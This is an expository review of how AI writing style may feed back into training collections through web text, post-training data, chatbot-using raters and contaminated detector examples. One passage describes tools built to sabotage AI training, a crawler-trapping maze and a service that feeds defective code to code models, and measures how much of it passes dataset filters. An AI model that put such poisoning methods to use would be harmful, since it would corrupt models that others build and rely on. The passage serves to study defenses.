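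The most doubtful assumption is that a model multiplies the rate in its training data. Post-training might instead give every new model the same rate, r, regardless of its earlier training data. The rate in the collection would then be (1 − a)h + ar. If r is 4h, the collection reaches 1.9h after one round and stays there. So the loop is dangerous only if each round multiplies the rate, which is hard to tell from models' overuse of a phrase.

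### How much model text reaches training collections

The style of AI writing clearly appears in published text, at least in academic papers and on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers start from when they build training data. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and the researchers checked them with two detectors. They estimate that 24% of the pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. This is more than twice the share that Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged a month earlier, but Visokay and colleagues sampled pages in every language and corrected for AI text that detectors miss. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year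 in the two years before.

The AI text is more common on sites that few others link to. In August 2026 it appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites and 11.6% of pages from the most connected, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. A developer who collected pages mainly from the most connected sites would therefore get less than half as much of it as one who collected mainly from the least connected.

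Developers also filter the archive before they train on it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested how well filters work against tools meant to sabotage AI training. One such tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl captured 53 of these pages in 2025. The researchers searched for 36 of them in FineWeb, a public training collection made from Common Crawl, and found one.

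Filters did much worse against Poison Fountain, a tool that serves faulty code. When researchers rebuilt the filters used for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, 93.6% of the tool's code passed, although about two-thirds of the samples they audited had defects. These filters seem to remove only what looks like junk. Chatbot prose usually looks competent, so it probably passes too, although the experiment didn't test it.

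Developers deliberately add some model-written text to training data. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers of the small Phi models added large amounts of model-written, textbook-style material to the pretraining text. Web filters do not limit text added this way.

### Model collapse and the reply to it

The best-known fear about such training is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose diversity and accuracy. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained indiscriminately on model-written data lose the rarest parts of the original data.

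Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives a simple account of why. Suppose that a word has frequency p, and that a model writes a batch of M words for the next model to learn from. The probability that the word never appears in the batch is

(1 − p)^M

A word with a frequency of one in a million has a 37% chance of missing from a batch of a million words, while a common word is almost certain to appear. If the next model learns only from that batch, any word missing from it is permanently lost.

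This drift doesn't favour any phrase, however. In Riis's theory, a word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next (k = 1). A phrase grows steadily only through selection, when authors, editors, ranking systems or filters choose which outputs to publish and keep. If they choose polished prose, the marks of polish spread. Riis proves these results for very simple models that predict each word from the few before it, and doesn't claim that modern language models follow the same equations.

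Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded to Shumailov's result, arguing that models avoid collapse when developers add synthetic text to the real text instead of replacing it. Each new model can then still learn rare forms from the human text. Later work has also made collapse look less likely in practice. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be milder under realistic training. Experiments by Chen, Waheed and colleagues fit this view. Their small models, of up to 1.4 billion parameters, did best when trained on a fairly balanced mixture of real and synthetic text. Too much synthetic text could hurt the models because it was less diverse.

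These results are mainly about how well a model performs, and a model can do well on tests while overusing "crucial". In the simple model above, keeping the human text only delayed the rise of a phrase whose frequency language models multiply. Gerstgrasser's reply therefore answers the fear of collapse well, but it is weaker against the fear that a style will slowly take over.

### What repeated training does to style

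Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, measured the effect on style directly. Liu had five small open models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, each write 3,000 short texts. Liu then trained each model on its own texts, had the new version write 3,000 more, and repeated this for ten rounds without adding any human text. The table shows how often GPT-2, the smallest model, used several features at the end compared with the beginning. The last column gives the average change per round.

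| Feature | Change after ten rounds | Average change per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% | +8.5% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% | +3.7% |
| Em dashes | +29% | +2.5% |
| Passive voice | −56% | −7.8% |
| Question marks | −92% | −22% |

Several of these changes make the text look more like a chatbot's. Sentences and words got longer and vocabulary became more varied, so the last version's text would have scored higher than the first's on a general measure of complexity. Liu's explanation is that constructions with more nested grammar, such as passives and questions, are easier to lose. This pattern was clear across the five models together, but in GPT-2 alone it could be chance (p = 0.14). The prompts may also have contributed, because all 32 were openings of plain statements, which make essays more likely and questions less likely.

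As a control, Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text in every round. The pattern disappeared, and no feature changed by more than about 5% a round. Hedges and em dashes grew by less than that on average when GPT-2 trained on its own output, so of the three rising features in the table, only the connecting words clearly outgrew the control.

The multiplier in these experiments is small. For the connecting words in GPT-2, k is about 1.09. Pythia-1.4B, one of the larger models, nearly quadrupled its use of hedges, which makes k about 1.15. If models wrote 30% of new text, a phrase with a multiplier of 1.15 would settle only 7% above the human rate. This conversion is rough, because each round trained the model on a small amount of text, and a large model trained from scratch might shift more. But it suggests that training models on one another's raw output strengthens the style slowly, and that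 a large share of human text would limit the effect.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two larger models, with 7 billion parameters each, on their own output for ten generations in English, German and Turkish. They tracked compositionality, how regularly the meaning of an expression follows from its parts. Without filtering, it rose at first and then fell. Selecting texts by how well they served a task maintained it, but discarding texts at random did not. This supports Riis's point that the outcome depends on what people select.

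### Habits that post-training creates anew

Readers notice much more overuse than these multipliers would produce. Base models train on the web, yet their writing is much closer to human writing than chatbots' is, so the habits seem to come mostly from post-training. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning and preference training may also make rare forms even rarer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites evidence that this kind of training narrows the range of concepts a model expresses.

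The Claude models used "rather than" about equally often whether they started from abstracts from 2019 or 2026. This suggests that the models use the phrase at a fixed rate instead of multiplying the rate in the text they are given. The evidence about training data is only indirect, because the abstracts were in the prompt.

If post-training determines how often a model uses a stylistic habit, the text developers use in post-training matters more than model text on the web, and a feedback loop can form through that text. The best-documented case is the goblin habit of OpenAI's models, which persisted because the company reused their answers as training examples. Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude may be another case, if its developers did train it on Claude's answers. In both cases the developers chose the training examples, so they could have removed them.

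### Raters who use chatbots

Raters can also feed the style back into AI models. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better may submit the chatbot's choice, which the developer will record as a human preference.

Some people paid for online tasks use chatbots to do them. *Crowd workers widely use LLMs for text production* estimates, from keystroke records and a classifier, that 33–46% of workers used a model when asked to summarise abstracts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The paper cautions that chatbots are unusually well suited to summarising. In a later study of Prolific participants, 34% said they had used a model to answer open-ended questions.

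*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers that a model seemed to have written. More than half of these 44 threw such answers out, but six kept them without special treatment. Since 38 of the 100 had collected data to train models, some text labeled as human-written may have come from a chatbot. The survey doesn't measure how much, because it counted the researchers who noticed such answers, not the answers. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

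All of these studies concern people who write answers rather than people who choose between two. The closest evidence on raters is journalism. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents about work for OpenAI, some of which involves rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers. The documents forbid contractors to use AI. Two of the contractors said that people had lost their jobs for it, and one contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Supervisors look for repeated words, em dashes and very fast work. The reporting shows that some contractors break the rule, but not how many, and these signs will miss anyone who hides their AI use well. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, sometimes picked the worse answer on purpose, which would weaken the other raters'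 preferences in the data.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labeled texts on subjective questions, and some of them saw labels suggested by a model. Those who saw the suggestions moved strongly toward the model's labels. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster. When the researchers used the new labels to grade the model, its F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels, although the model hadn't improved. The experiment didn't involve writing style, but a chatbot could sway raters in the same way if they consult it about which answer reads better.

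Developers often use models instead of human raters. Evidence on these judges so far concerns single habits, such as a preference for "not X, but Y" and "rather than". Their bias can matter more than a human rater's. Two people often dislike different sentences, so their objections partly cancel out, while one model that judges 270,000 pairs makes the same small mistake in all of them. Haverals and Martin's result complicates the idea that models prefer machine-written text, because their models preferred passages labelled as human, even when GPT-4 had written them. A model judge can therefore favour the features of machine prose and still mark down a text labelled as machine-written.

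### Whether raters come to like the style or tire of it

People tend to like things more as they become familiar, up to a point, and then tire of them. Either tendency could affect raters, but the argument for a feedback loop depends on raters liking the style more as it becomes familiar.

Some evidence is consistent with growing approval of AI writing. Raters tend to be young, and Juzek and Ward cite research in which young people preferred AI-generated text to human text. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and Aji, in which people preferred polished answers to less polished ones with more substance. But neither finding shows that exposure to AI text caused the preference. Young people may have other reasons for theirs, and people liked polish long before chatbots.

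Other evidence is consistent with raters tiring of overused words, at least the well-known ones. In Juzek and Ward's experiments, participants tended to disfavour abstracts with "delve" or "nuanced" but not those with other overused words. The evidence is statistically weak, but if raters reject the words they recognise and reward the ones they don't, each habit would weaken as it became well known, while less visible ones could grow.

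The two readers in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study did not find "rather than" steadily more annoying, but their task lasted only a few sessions, so it is weak evidence about someone who has rated chatbot answers for two years. To test the claim properly, a developer would have to give the same pairs of answers to new and experienced raters, or to the same raters a year apart.

### What works against the loop

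Authors remove the AI habits they recognise from their drafts. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) treats such vocabulary changes in preprints as people and models adapting to each other. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* reports a newer count of abstracts from three fields, in which "delve" fell from 2.75% of abstracts in 2024 to 0.12% in the part of 2026 covered so far. Authors' edits lower k because the text collected for the next round of training has fewer of the well-known AI words than the chatbot's draft.

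Developers seem to remove habits too. Em dashes almost vanished between two successive versions of Claude Opus. Graphite, which counted the dashes, did not learn why, but such a steep drop within one version is hard to explain unless the developer intended it. In the simple model, k for the em dash is now close to 0. If models wrote 30% of new text and never used the dash, the loop would settle with em dashes at 70% of the human rate.

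New models also bring new habits, so many phrases don't stay overused long enough for the effect to compound. Suppose that for two rounds models use a phrase at four times its rate in their training text, and after that they match the training text. With a = 0.3 and no old text in the collection, the phrase's rate in the training text climbs to 2.98h, then falls to 1.59h, 1.18h and 1.05h. A rhetorical move may outlast its wording, though, and a developer who suppresses "rather than" may get more of "X, not Y". If the loop strengthens anything over many generations, it is more likely to be such a move than a single word.

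The release of new models also makes filtering harder. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested the detector Pangram on 100 abstracts from 2010 and on versions of them written by several models. In March 2026, soon after the release of GPT-5.4, Pangram classified 66% of that model's abstracts as fully human, although nobody had tried to disguise them. It classified all the human abstracts correctly. A later version did much better, presumably because the company had added text from GPT-5.4 to its training examples. A developer who uses a detector to filter AI writing out of web text would therefore miss much of the newest models' writing until the detector was updated.

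### When machine text passes for human examples

A detector learns from a set of human writing and a set of model writing. If model text gets into the human set, the detector learns to treat some marks of machine writing as human.

Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist, argued in 2026 that this feedback is already happening. According to TechRadar, Mıhcı counted words associated with AI in 18,989 abstracts published from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022, these words rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience. In mathematics they rose from 0.9 to 1.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Mıhcı's explanation is that authors have a second model rewrite a chatbot's draft, approve the result and publish it under a human name. Mıhcı argues that the text can then serve as an example of human writing.

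The measured word counts agree with larger studies. The rest of the argument is conjecture, because the counts can't show how many abstracts went through a second model, whether any of them entered a detector's examples of human writing, or whether detectors got worse as a result. Mıhcı also founded HumanizeMy.ai, a company that rewrites AI text to sound human, and so benefits if people think detectors are failing.

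Independent evidence supports the first part of the argument. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram gave high scores to many academic texts that AI had written or revised, but that most of these texts no longer scored high after the researchers "humanised" them. Rewritten text can therefore pass as human with at least some detectors.

The effect of this contamination on a detector depends on which traces of AI style survive the rewriting. The invented cue appears in 40% of AI texts and 5% of human ones. If a fifth of the "human" examples were really AI texts with the cue intact, it would appear in 12% of those examples, and AI texts would seem to use it only 3.3 times as often as people, not eight times. If the rewriting had reduced the cue to the human rate, the contamination would not distort this comparison. But any trace that survives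 rewriting would appear in both sets of examples, so the detector would learn to ignore the traces it needs to catch rewritten text.

The obvious way to keep AI text out of the human examples is to take them from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues similarly use web pages from before 2022 to estimate their detectors' false alarm rates. They also let those rates shift for later years, because a detector's accuracy on old pages may not hold for new ones. Anderson and colleagues describe the problem as one for all of linguistics, since researchers can no longer presume that a person wrote a given text. Old text avoids contamination, but people's writing keeps changing, so a detector trained only on human writing from 2021 could misclassify writing by someone who has since picked up "boast" or "showcase" as AI-generated.
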